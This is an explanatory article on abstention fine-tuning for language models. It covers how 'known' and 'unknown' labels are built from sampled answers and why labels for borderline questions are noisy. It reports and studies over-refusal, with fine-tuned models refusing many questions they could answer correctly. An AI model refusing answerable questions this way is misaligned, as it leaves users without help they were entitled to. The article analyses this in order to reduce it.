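# Unreliable labels for borderline questions when training language models to abstain

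## How a model's own answers become abstention training data

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. It usually answers a factual question even if it did not learn the relevant fact in training, and its invented answers, called hallucinations, read much like correct ones. One way to reduce hallucinations is to get the model to abstain, which means replying "I don't know" instead of guessing.

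*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as refusing to answer a query, and includes partial forms such as hedged answers. It gives three reasons to abstain. The question may have no answer, because it is ambiguous or rests on a false premise. Answering may conflict with human values, as when someone asks for help with something dangerous. Or the question may be answerable, but the model is unlikely to get it right. The work described here concerns the third case. Every question in a trivia set has an answer, but a particular model may not be able to produce it.

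Abstention fine-tuning further trains a model to answer the questions it knows and to reply "I don't know" to the rest. The training data must therefore separate the questions the model knows from those it doesn't. No list of these exists, so researchers make one by testing the model and sorting the questions by how well it answers them.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning gives no reason to abstain

Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from general text and continues its training on a smaller set of examples, here questions paired with correct answers. The usual objective is the cross-entropy loss. For a question $q$ whose target reply has tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$, it is

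$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log P(t_i \mid q, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

which is small when the model gives high probability to each token of the target. Now suppose every target in the set is an answer. Whatever probability the model puts on "I don't know" is probability it does not put on the target, so it raises the loss, and it does so for hopeless questions just as much as for easy ones. Nothing in the data makes abstaining the better reply.

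Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) based *R-Tuning* on the view that a model learns nearly all its facts in pre-training. They argue that a fine-tuning set written by people will therefore contain questions whose answers the model never learned, and that training on the correct answers to those questions teaches it to guess. They also tested models on questions that have no answer, with a prompt that explicitly allowed refusal. On FalseQA, a set of questions that contradict common sense, ordinary fine-tuning lowered LLaMA-13B's refusal rate from 24% to 6% but raised the 7-billion-parameter version's from 9% to 18%. Both fine-tuned models still tried to answer most of the questions. With R-Tuning instead, both refused about 96% of them.

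### The procedure

The general recipe for building abstention data runs as follows.

1. Sample $N$ answers from the model to each training question.
2. Grade each answer against the reference answer that comes with the dataset.
3. Compute the sampled accuracy $\hat p = k/N$, where $k$ is the number of correct answers.
4. Compare it with an accuracy threshold $\tau$. The question gets the label "known" if $\hat p \ge \tau$ and "unknown" otherwise.
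5. Keep the reference answer as the target for a known question. For an unknown one, put "I don't know" in its place.
6. Fine-tune the model on the resulting pairs with the cross-entropy loss.

The sampled accuracy $\hat p$ estimates the model's true chance $p$ of answering the question correctly. Measuring $p$ exactly would take infinitely many samples, so the "known" and "unknown" labels are based on $\hat p$.

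R-Tuning sets $N$ to 1. The model answers each training question once, and the question goes into the "certain" set if the answer matches the reference and into the "uncertain" set otherwise. Sampled accuracy can then only be 0 or 1, so the choice of threshold has no effect. This takes little compute, but it treats a lucky guess the same as a fact the model always gets right.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, drew ten answers per question instead, reasoning that a model is more confident of some facts than others and that one answer cannot show how confident it is. Their questions came from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia with reference answers. Its training set has 87,622 questions, so labeling them required close to 880,000 generated answers before any fine-tuning. They sampled at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's token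 probabilities unchanged, and excluded the least likely tokens. By default, they counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right, the strictest threshold the method allows.

Sampling ten answers per question has since become common for open-ended questions. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) does this in its CRaFT method. *GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does too, and sets the threshold at 0.5, so five correct answers are enough. For multiple-choice questions, both papers instead use the probability that the model gives to the correct option's letter. This is easy with only a few options, but a free-form answer can be worded in too many ways for it to work.

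Any mistake in grading the model's answers carries over into the labels. A model asked for a city may reply with a sentence, so R-Tuning checks whether the first few tokens of the output contain the reference answer, and Cheng and colleagues check whether the reference appears anywhere in the reply. They cite earlier work in which this kind of matching agreed with human graders about 90% of the time on TriviaQA and over 80% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. CRaFT requires an exact match, which is stricter. The all-ten rule is especially vulnerable to grading errors, because wrongly rejecting one correct answer is enough to label a known question as unknown.

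The founding methods differ most in their training target. The main version of R-Tuning keeps the correct answer to every question and adds a prompt asking whether the model is sure, followed by "I am sure" for the certain set or "I am unsure" for the uncertain one. Zhang and colleagues also tried a variant that replaces each answer in the uncertain set with one of sixteen stock phrases of ignorance. They disliked that it throws away good reference answers and that the trained model can give an answer or an admission of doubt but never both. The variant still worked on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, where the 7B model answered 44% of questions from familiar domains and got 86% of those right, compared with 64% over all questions after ordinary fine-tuning.

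On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, the same variant answered fewer than one question in ten and got 46% of those right. The untrained model had scored 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. It must have guessed the answers to many of the questions labeled "certain", and such labels carry little information about what a model knows.

Later work has still mostly used substitution. Cheng and colleagues use a fixed refusal sentence as the target for every unknown question. For known questions, they depart slightly from the recipe above and use one of the model's own correct answers, where others use the reference answer. Fine-tuning on the known questions then teaches the model when to answer without teaching it new facts.

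One more option drops the reference answers from the sorting altogether. Zhang and colleagues also sampled ten answers per question and ranked the questions by the entropy of those answers,

$$u = -\sum_j f_j \ln f_j,$$

where $f_j$ is the share of the samples that give answer $j$. The half with the highest entropy got the "unsure" ending. This measures certainty, meaning how much the sampled answers agree with one another, and not accuracy: ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero and land in the "sure" half. On the authors' score for how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, the variant nevertheless beat the original in eight of twelve comparisons. It won all six on ParaRel and only two of six on MMLU.

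The last step is ordinary fine-tuning. Both groups compute the loss only on the reply. R-Tuning makes one pass over the data. Cheng and colleagues make ten and keep the checkpoint that does best on held-out questions, except with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. For that model they used the final checkpoint, because the one with the lowest held-out loss tended to refuse many questions it should have answered. Evidently, a low loss on these labels does not guarantee good abstention.

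Labels work better when they come from the answers of the model being trained. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on labels made from the answers of two other models of the same size. The share of test questions it answered correctly fell from 28.6% with its own labels to 18.4% with labels from Mistral-7B and 8.9% with labels from Baichuan2-7B. Wrongful refusals rose from 19% of the test questions to 28% and 36%, respectively. The other models' label sets contained more "unknown" questions, which explains some of the decline. The rest presumably comes from teaching the model to refuse questions it can answer because another model couldn't.

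### Moving the threshold

Under the all-ten rule, 45.05% of the 11,313 test questions counted as known for Llama-2-7b-chat. Cheng and colleagues sorted the fine-tuned model's replies into four groups. The model answered 28.57% of all questions correctly and 6.00% incorrectly. Refusals of questions labeled unknown made up 46.19% of the replies, and refusals of questions labeled known made up 19.24%. The original model, when only instructed to say "I don't know" if it did not know, gave more correct answers (37.36%) but far fewer correct refusals (29.58%). The "truthful rate", the sum of correct answers and correct refusals, was 66.93% with the instruction and 74.75% with fine-tuning.

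The 19.24% is worrying because it amounts to about 43% of all the questions labelled known. Wen and colleagues find the same side effect reported elsewhere, and the CRaFT and GRAIT papers both take it as their starting point, calling it over-refusal. The CRaFT paper describes it as a fall in accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57%. This is slightly loose, because the first figure is the share of questions the model got right in all ten tries. Its accuracy on a single try would have been higher, so the loss would have been larger.

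Some of the excess caution comes from the way plain fine-tuning uses the labels, rather than from the labels themselves. Cheng and colleagues also used the same kind of labels for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. They marked a correct answer as better than a refusal for known questions, and a refusal as better than a wrong answer for unknown ones. The resulting model answered 39.30% of the test questions correctly and correctly refused 38.59%.

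Cheng and colleagues also varied the threshold from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. As the threshold rose, more questions were labeled unknown, and the fine-tuned model gave fewer correct answers and more correct refusals. The truthful rate rose throughout. They conclude that a high threshold helps the model tell what it knows from what it doesn't, and that a low one makes the model more helpful.

The second half of that conclusion is safer than the first. The truthful rate counts a refusal as truthful whenever the question is labeled unknown. At a threshold of 1.0, 54.95% of the test questions have that label, so a model that refused every question would score 54.95%. If the test labels changed with the threshold, as the definition of the rate suggests, then raising the threshold also raised the score a model could get by refusing everything, and some of the increase in the truthful rate is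 not evidence of self-knowledge.

They also found a way to postpone choosing a threshold until the model is in use. They pooled the datasets from all ten thresholds, labelled each prompt with a confidence level matching its threshold, and fine-tuned one model on the combined data. A user can then ask for cautious or bold behaviour. At the cautious setting the truthful rate was 75.91%, slightly better than that of the model trained on the all-ten labels alone. But someone still has to choose the setting, and there is no principle for doing so in the threshold sweep.

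### What the threshold should be

Ordinary accuracy gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a mistake or an abstention. Under that rule, a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining, so a model tuned to score well will always guess.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a rule that charges for mistakes. A correct answer earns $1-\tau$, a wrong one earns $-\tau$, and abstention earns 0. If the model's chance of being correct is $p$, the expected score from answering is

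$$p(1-\tau) + (1-p)(-\tau) = p - \tau.$$

Abstaining always scores zero, so the model should answer when $p > \tau$ and abstain when $p < \tau$. When $p = \tau$, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

With $\tau = 0.85$, a correct answer scores 0.15 and a mistake scores $-0.85$, so it takes nearly six correct answers to offset one error. This setting might suit a medical reference tool. If the model gets a question right 95% of the time, its expected score for answering is $0.95 \times 0.15 - 0.05 \times 0.85 = 0.10$, and it should answer. At 80%, the expected score is $-0.05$, and the model should abstain.

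This links the threshold in the labelling procedure to the relative weight of mistakes and correct answers. GRAIT's threshold of 0.5 implies that a mistake is exactly as bad as a correct answer is good. Cheng and colleagues' threshold of 1.0, taken literally, implies that a correct answer is worth nothing, so no question would be worth answering. In practice their rule is milder, because it applies to ten samples and not to $p$ itself. A question passes with probability $p^{10}$, which reaches one half at $p \approx 0.93$.

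Under the scoring rule, a question should be labeled known if $p$ is at or above $\tau$ and unknown if it is below. But as Terven and colleagues point out, an incentive to answer only when $p > \tau$ does not give the model its own $p$. The people writing the labels don't have $p$ either, only the estimate $\hat p$.

### Three questions

Suppose a model's true chance of a correct answer is 0.95 on one question, 0.5 on a second and 0.05 on a third. The table gives the probability that each question is labelled known, assuming the answers are independent. With ten answers, a threshold of 0.85 requires at least nine correct, since eight give a sampled accuracy of 0.8.

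| True chance $p$ | One answer | Ten answers, τ = 0.5 | Ten answers, τ = 0.85 | Ten answers, τ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | over 99.9% | 91.4% | 59.9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 62.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The third question is easy to label correctly. Ten answers will almost surely contain nine or ten mistakes, so the target becomes "I don't know" under any of these thresholds.

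At a threshold of 0.85, the second question is nearly always labeled unknown, which is correct. At 0.5, it is almost as likely to be labeled known as unknown. If the sample contains five correct answers, the model trains on the reference answer, but if it contains four, the same model trains on "I don't know" because of chance differences in sampling.

The first question, by contrast, has an almost certain label at the 0.5 threshold but an unreliable one under the all-ten rule. One wrong answer out of ten gets it labeled unknown, which happens two times in five even though the model almost always answers it correctly.

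A borderline question is one that the model answers inconsistently, with a true chance of a correct answer, $p$, near the accuracy threshold, $\tau$. Moving the threshold makes a different set of questions borderline. Wrong labels on these questions can harm training, even though each one seems harmless by itself because the expected score from answering, $p - \tau$, is close to zero. The model trains on all the labels at once, and two questions it finds equally hard can have opposite targets. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) traces a loss of performance to these examples, whose contradictory gradients (the adjustments that training makes to a model's weights) blur the boundary between answering and abstaining that the model is supposed to learn.

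## Why borderline questions get unreliable labels

Drawing more answers from the model helps with an unreliable label only when the cause is too few answers. Labels also go wrong when the threshold rule favors one label, the grader makes mistakes, the model guesses well, or rewording a question changes the model's answer. More samples fix none of these problems, and they make a strict threshold more biased.

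### Too few answers

Each sampled answer is a fresh draw from the same probabilities, so the number of correct answers among $N$ follows a binomial distribution. A question gets the label "known" with probability

$$P(\text{known}) = \sum_{k=\lceil \tau N\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{N-k},$$

where $\lceil \tau N\rceil$ is $\tau N$ rounded up to a whole number. With ten answers and a threshold of 0.5, a question with $p = 0.4$ should come out as unknown, but it reaches the required five correct answers 37% of the time. A question with $p = 0.6$ should come out as known and misses the mark 17% of the time. Further from the threshold the errors almost vanish: a question with $p = 0.1$ gets the label "known" in 0.2% of cases.

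The table gives the chance of a wrong label at a threshold of 0.5 for different numbers of answers.

| True chance $p$ | 1 answer | 10 answers | 20 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 37% | 24% | 3% |
| 0.45 | 45% | 50% | 41% | 18% |
| 0.55 | 45% | 26% | 25% | 13% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 17% | 13% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

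At $p = 0.45$, ten answers give a slightly less reliable label than one, because a five-five tie counts as known and occurs 23% of the time. The rule "at least five out of ten" therefore acts as a threshold of about 0.45, and it mislabels questions just below 0.5 more often than those just above.

How many answers would be enough? The sampled accuracy $\hat p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. For $\hat p$ to land on the correct side of $\tau$ 95% of the time, the gap between $p$ and $\tau$ has to be at least 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

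$$N \ge \frac{1.645^2\,p(1-p)}{(p-\tau)^2}.$$

With $p = 0.55$ and $\tau = 0.5$, this comes to about 270 answers. Generating that many for every question in the TriviaQA training set would take nearly 24 million answers. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the requirement, so a question with $p = 0.51$ needs about 6,800 answers. A researcher could generate far fewer answers by stopping early on easy questions, but most of the answers are needed for the borderline ones. The extra sampling would also bring little benefit, since answering a question with $p = 0.51$ gains only 0.01 over abstaining under the scoring rule that awards $p - \tau$.

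The share of wrong labels in a training set depends on how many questions are close to the threshold. If $p$ took every value between 0 and 1 equally often, using one answer per question would mislabel 25% of the questions, and using ten would mislabel 12%. Real question sets probably have fewer wrong labels than this, because models tend to get many questions nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

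Measurements on real models also show quickly diminishing returns from extra samples. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 20 answers per question from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured how many agreed with the model's default answer. They scored how well this agreement separated correct default answers from wrong ones by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. On TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 0.83 with two samples to 0.88 with five, 0.89 with ten and 0.90 with twenty. Because this tests certainty rather than sampled accuracy, it is only indirect evidence about the labels. It suggests that ten samples are plenty for ranking questions, though they are far too few for placing a borderline question on the right side of the threshold.

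### A strict threshold leans towards "unknown"

If all ten answers must be correct, a question the model answers correctly with probability $p = 0.9$ passes with probability $0.9^{10} = 0.35$, so it gets the label "unknown" 65% of the time.

Whether this counts as an error depends on what the rule is for. If the threshold really is 1.0, "unknown" is the right label for a question the model has a 0.9 chance of answering correctly. But hardly anyone wants a model to refuse questions that it gets right nine times out of ten. If the aim is a model that answers whenever it has at least an 80% chance of being correct, the label is wrong, and the rule errs predictably toward "unknown".

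Repeated labelling can correct errors caused by noise, but not those caused by the all-ten rule. If a researcher labelled the question with $p = 0.6$ many times under the 0.5 threshold and kept the majority label, the mistakes would cancel and the question would come out as "known". Under the all-ten rule, the same procedure would label the question with $p = 0.9$ "unknown". Requiring every answer to be correct in a larger sample would make this worse. The question with $p = 0.9$ would fail 88% of the time if the rule required twenty correct answers out of twenty, and almost always if it required a hundred out of a hundred. Even a question with $p = 0.99$ would fail the hundred-answer rule 63% of the time.

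Errors in the other direction are rare. With the same 80% target, a question with $p = 0.7$ should be labeled unknown, and the rule labels it known less than 3% of the time. So the rule mostly errs by labeling known questions as unknown. For Llama-2-7b-chat, Cheng and colleagues found that the rule labels 75% of Natural Questions and 55% of TriviaQA as unknown. The model must not know the answers to many of these questions, but we can't tell from the totals how many are labeled unknown only because the rule is strict.

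The all-ten rule still has sampling noise, but at higher values of $p$. Between $p = 0.87$ and $p = 0.97$, the chance of passing climbs from 25% to 74%, so two questions in this range that the model answers equally well can easily get opposite labels. A designer who wants a cautious model would do better to choose an explicit threshold, such as 0.8, and estimate whether $p$ exceeds it, because the effective threshold of the all-ten rule depends on the number of answers drawn.

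### Grading errors

So far the calculations have assumed a perfect grader, but string matching agrees with people on only about 90% of TriviaQA answers.

Some labels are unreliable because the question or its reference answer is flawed. *ECUAS$_n$* (2026), a paper on evaluating systems that report their own uncertainty, reviewed a random sample of TriviaQA by hand and discarded questions that were garbled by typos, had nonsense in the reference answer, or had answers that had changed over time, such as who was the last British man to reach a Grand Slam singles final. A model that gives the current answer to that question is marked wrong against the old reference. Of the 455 questions kept, 256 needed no review because every system tested had matched the reference exactly. On each of the other 199, at least one system's answer did not match, and a person had to judge whether it was correct.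 Many of the unmatched answers were presumably wrong, but an exact-match rule would have rejected any correct ones too.

Language models now do much of the grading, and they seem to be better at it. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a comparison on 336 TriviaQA questions in which GPT-4o agreed with human graders 97% of the time, but warns that the remaining errors can pass into the training targets. The paper's own targets average over many questions, which reduces the effect of any single mistake. A known or unknown label is based on the answers to only one question, so it lacks this averaging across questions.

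The judge in *Purging the Gray Zone* is a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As a check, the researchers had a second model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, grade the same answers and computed Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}.$$

Here $A_o$ is the share of answers on which the two judges agree, and $A_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each gave its verdicts at random in the same proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.96 on TriviaQA, 0.93 on SimpleQA (short factual questions written to be hard for GPT-4), 0.91 on Natural Questions and 0.83 on SciQ (science exam questions). If both judges accept about as many answers as Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets right on each set, these values mean they disagree on roughly 2% of the TriviaQA answers and 7% of the SciQ answers.

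The researchers reviewed the SciQ disagreements by hand. Some SciQ questions have several valid answers, but the dataset lists only one, and the judges disagreed about answers that were arguably correct. Kappa probably understates this problem because both judges read the same reference, and when both reject a valid alternative, that counts as agreement.

The effect of grading errors on the labels depends on how random the errors are. If a grader rejects a random 10% of correct answers, a question needs a true $p$ of about 0.56 to average a sampled accuracy of 0.5, and a question that the model always answers correctly passes the all-ten rule only 35% of the time. Real errors are less random. If the reference is "Samuel Clemens" and the model answers "Mark Twain" ten times out of ten, a strict string match gives a sampled accuracy of zero, and more samples would not change it. If the model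 instead alternates between two valid answers and the dataset lists only one, its sampled accuracy hovers around 0.5 and the question looks borderline, even though the model is always right.

Formatting causes similar failures. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025) asked models to give the letter of a multiple-choice answer on the first line, and cut most replies off after three tokens to save computation. A reply that opened with "The answer is" would be cut off before the letter. Matching rules that look for the reference answer anywhere in a reply make the opposite error, because they pass a reply that lists several candidates if one of them is right.

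### Lucky guesses

A model that knows nothing about a four-option question and picks at random is right a quarter of the time, so labeling from one sampled answer per question, as R-Tuning does, marks 25% of such questions as "known". Requiring at least half of ten sampled answers to be correct lowers this share to 8%, and requiring all ten lowers it to about one in a million.

For this reason, *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) treats ten correct answers out of ten as a sign of real knowledge. The argument holds if the model guesses at random each time. But a language model that does not know the answer may still favour one option because of its letter or wording, and pick it repeatedly. If that option happens to be right, the model can score ten out of ten without knowing the answer.

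Pinhanez and colleagues found that a model often repeats the same answer to a question, even when that answer is wrong. They asked each question ten times, using MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, and called an answer consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times. At a low sampling temperature of 0.3, deepseek-llm-7b answered 74% of the questions consistently. It was consistently right on 41% of all questions and consistently wrong on 33%.

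The consistent misses give a rough estimate of how many consistent hits are luck. If every consistent miss came from a model repeatedly picking an option it had no real reason to prefer, and these picks fell evenly on the four options, there would be one lucky consistent hit for every three consistent misses. The 33% of questions consistently missed would then imply another 11% consistently answered correctly by luck, which is more than a quarter of the questions that seem known. This estimate could be too high, because wrong options are written to be tempting and many misses therefore come from misconceptions. It could also be too low, because a model that rules out two wrong options and settles on one of the other two gets, on average, one lucky hit for every miss.

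If a model makes the same lucky guess almost every time it is asked a question, its chance of answering correctly is close to 1, and "known" is the right label for the question in that form. Strictly speaking, this is not label noise. But the model's correct answer depends on the exact form of the question.

### Wording and sampling settings

Ni and colleagues define a model's accuracy on a question as the total probability of all the correct responses,

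$$\text{Accuracy}_\theta(q) = \sum_{r} p_\theta^{\pi}(r \mid q)\;\mathbb{I}[r \text{ is correct}],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $r$ runs over the possible responses, $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and $\pi$ is the decoding policy, meaning the rules for turning token probabilities into text. This is the true chance $p$, written out in full. The wording of $q$ and the choice of $\pi$ are both part of the definition, so a change in either one changes $p$.

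Rewording alone changes many answers. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tests a model with about a billion parameters on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice grade-school science questions. Rephrasing the options turned 149 right answers wrong and 102 wrong answers right. Accuracy fell by only 1.9 points because most of the flips cancelled out, but the 251 flips amount to about a tenth of the questions. In one case, the model picked the correct option when it read "negative three charge" but not when it read "charge of -3".

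Paraphrasing also affects larger models. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that paraphrasing ARC questions lowered the accuracy of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 6 to 10 points, with flips in both directions. A net fall of 6 points means that at least 6% of the questions went from right to wrong, and the total number of flips was higher if any went from wrong to right. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by reporting a separate rate for each direction, which is what the labelling problem requires.

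The flips don't seem to come from clumsy paraphrases, so careful wording may not prevent them. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which trains a model to write paraphrases that expose unstable answers, finds that the harmful paraphrases were much like the harmless ones in length and grammatical complexity. It tested Qwen2.5-3B on simple factual questions.

Ten answers to one wording therefore measure the model's accuracy on that wording only. Suppose the model gets a question right 80% of the time under half of its natural phrasings and 20% of the time under the other half. Averaged over what users might type, $p$ is 0.5, so the question is as borderline as possible. Yet ten samples produce the label "known" more than 99% of the time if the dataset has one of the favourable phrasings, and 3% of the time if it has one of the unfavourable ones. Either label would look very reliable. Spreading the same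 ten samples over several paraphrases would expose the problem without requiring extra answers.

Sampling temperature also affects how reliable the labels are. Temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one, so low temperatures favour tokens that were already likely. If a question has two possible one-token answers and the correct one has a probability of 0.6 at $T = 1$, that probability rises to 0.79 at $T = 0.3$. The chance of a wrong label from ten samples at the 0.5 threshold then drops from 17% to under 1%. If the correct answer starts at 0.4 instead, its probability falls to 0.21, which makes the question's "unknown" label more reliable too.

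Labels made under one decoding setting may not match how the model behaves under another. Cheng and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0 to make their labels, but nearly all their tests used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. Suppose a model gives the correct answer in 40% of samples and each of six wrong answers in 10%. With a threshold of 0.5, the question is labeled unknown, but greedy decoding will usually produce the right answer.

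### How many questions are borderline

The table shows the share of MMLU-Redux questions that each model answered inconsistently in Pinhanez and colleagues' repetition trials. A model's answers to a question count as inconsistent if no single option came up nine or more times in ten.

| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (no instruction training) | 47% | 75% | 89% |
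| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| deepseek-llm-7b | 26% | 51% | 66% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B-instruct | 4% | 9% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2% | 4% | 6% |

These questions don't exactly match the borderline ones, because the trials measure agreement rather than accuracy. A model that alternates between two wrong options is inconsistent on a question it never gets right. At temperature 1.0, Llama-3-8B-instruct was inconsistent on half the questions, and on 29% of all questions its most frequent choice was wrong. Some of those belong firmly in the unknown group. But a question answered correctly nine times out of ten counts as consistent here and still fails the all-ten rule. The table is therefore a fair guide to the middle of the range but a poor one for strict thresholds.

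Borderline questions make up a substantial share of the questions for models of around 8 billion parameters, and a temperature of 1.0, the usual choice for making labels, produces the most of them. The problem looks much smaller for the 70-billion-parameter models, at least on multiple-choice questions. Free-form trivia may well be different, because a model can spread its answers over many names instead of four choices.

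A reproducible accuracy score is little evidence that a model's labels are reproducible. Llama-3-8B-instruct averaged 61.6% accuracy at temperature 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points over ten runs, while half of its individual answers were unstable.

### What the label discards

Even if all of these problems were solved and $p$ could be measured exactly, the label would record only which side of the threshold a question is on. At a threshold of 0.5, a question with $p = 0.49$ would get "I don't know" as its target, while questions with $p = 0.51$ and $p = 0.99$ would both get the reference answer. The label omits the distance $|p - \tau|$, which is exactly the score that a wrong decision loses under the scoring rule.

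With ten samples, there are eleven possible counts of correct answers, from zero to ten, and the label reduces them to two values. Assume again that every value of $p$ is equally likely beforehand. If a question got ten correct answers, the chance that its true $p$ is below 0.5 is about one in two thousand. With six correct answers the chance is 27%, and with five it is 50%. All three questions go into the training set as "known" with equal weight, because the labelling procedure discards the counts that show the first label is nearly certain and the third is as likely to be wrong as right.

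### Three different boundaries

Papers on abstention often refer to "the decision boundary" or "the knowledge boundary" as if there were only one. There are at least three.

The accuracy threshold $\tau$ is a cutoff for $p$, which is how often the original model answers a question correctly with a given prompt and decoding policy. Whoever makes the labels can change this cutoff.

A probe has its own boundary. The probe in *Purging the Gray Zone* is a logistic regression on a model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes internally as it processes a question. The probe learns weights $w$ and an offset $b$ from questions labeled known or unknown. Its boundary is a hyperplane, the flat surface of hidden states $x$ where $w^\top x + b = 0$ and the predicted probability that the question is known is 50%.

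The last boundary is the point at which the fine-tuned model switches from answering to abstaining. Under greedy decoding, the model abstains when the opening of "I don't know" is more likely than the opening of any answer. Nobody sets this point directly. It depends on the labels, the training method and the mix of examples. *Purging the Gray Zone* held the training set at 20,000 questions and raised the share labelled known, and the resulting models gave both more correct answers and more wrong ones. Fine-tuning may also change what the model knows, which would shift $p$.

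A question can be close to one of these boundaries and far from the others. If a model correctly answers a question about an obscure river 19 times in 20, the question is far from an accuracy threshold of 0.5. But its hidden state may resemble those of other river questions, half of which the model gets wrong, and in that case the question lies on the probe's hyperplane. And if most river questions in the training set had "I don't know" as their target, the fine-tuned model may refuse to answer it. Raising the threshold to 0.95 makes the question borderline by accuracy but does not change a probe trained on single graded answers.

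*Purging the Gray Zone* places the label noise near the hyperplane, partly because the probe does little better than chance there. But any imperfect classifier does badly near its boundary. If half of the questions in that region had $p = 1$ and the other half $p = 0$, every label could be correct and the probe could still do no better than chance. Its low accuracy shows that a linear reading of the hidden state cannot separate those questions. Showing that the labels are wrong would require sampling more answers to the questions near the hyperplane and checking whether the labels change.

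*Not One Belief* (2026) shows that a model's switch to abstaining can be far from any accuracy threshold. One experiment used 81 TriviaQA questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly twice in a conversation. These questions were far from borderline, because further turns in the same conversation had fixed only three by the tenth turn, and starting afresh fixed none. When a prompt then allowed the model to abstain if it was not confident, it abstained on 94% of them. It also abstained on 62% of the questions that it had answered correctly both times. The experiment involved no abstention fine-tuning, so noisy labels did not contribute to these refusals.

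## How unreliable labels cause both excess abstention and excess hallucination

A wrong label on a borderline question does little harm to the score on that question, because under Terven and colleagues' scoring rule a wrong decision in either direction lowers the expected score by only $|p-\tau|$. At a threshold of 0.5, refusing a question with $p = 0.55$ lowers the expected score by 0.05, while refusing one with $p = 0.95$ lowers it by nine times as much.

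Even a large number of these mistakes lowers the average score only slightly. If every value of $p$ is equally common and each label is based on ten answers with a threshold of 0.5, 12% of the labels are wrong. A model that reproduced every label, including the wrong ones, would average 0.114 points per question, compared with 0.125 for perfect decisions. Larger losses must have another cause, most likely that training on one question changes the model's replies to others.

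### How one label affects other questions

Fine-tuning adjusts weights that the model uses for every question. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that wrongly refuse harmless requests, borrows an equation from Ren and Sutherland for this effect. It describes how one training step on a question $x$ with target $y$ changes the output for another question $x'$:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\lambda\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y).$$

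Here $\pi$ gives the probability of each possible next token, and $\lambda$, the learning rate, sets the step size. $G$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$, which sets the direction and strength of the correction. $K$ measures the similarity of the two questions by comparing how the model's output on each depends on its weights. $A$ converts the result into a change in log-probabilities for $x'$. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds that $K$ stays fairly stable during training, so two questions that strongly affect each other at the start will probably keep doing so.

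The equation covers a single token, but the first token may be enough to determine whether a model answers or refuses. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites evidence that the first token largely determines this for unsafe requests. It probably also determines whether a model says "I don't know", although that evidence doesn't cover abstention.

Now take 100 questions about minor rivers that the model processes almost identically. Some have a reference answer as their target and the rest have "I don't know". Each step on an answer makes the model more likely to answer all 100, and each step on a refusal makes it less likely. Let $s$ be the probability of answering and $\tilde u$ the share of the 100 with the label "known". Leaving aside which answer the model gives, the average cross-entropy loss is

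$$L(s) = -\tilde u \ln s - (1-\tilde u)\ln(1-s).$$

The loss has zero slope only at $s = \tilde u$, so training drives the probability of answering towards the share of "known" labels among similar questions. If 46 of the 100 questions are labeled "known", the model ends up with a 46% probability of answering each one. If decoding picks the likelier option, the model then refuses all 100, including those correctly labeled "known".

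The contradictory gradients that *Purging the Gray Zone* identifies as the problem do not by themselves stop the model from learning, because they balance when its probability of abstaining matches the share of "abstain" labels among similar questions. The harm depends on how far wrong labels have shifted that share.

Zhu and colleagues tried to measure how often similar questions have opposite targets, which they call static conflict. For each unknown question, they found the known question with the most similar hidden state, and counted a conflict if the cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way) exceeded a cutoff. Conflicts were still common at a cutoff of 0.97. This method may overstate the problem, since prompts written to the same template can have similar hidden states whatever their subject. A conflict doesn't imply a wrong label either, because a model can know a fact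 about one river but not about another.

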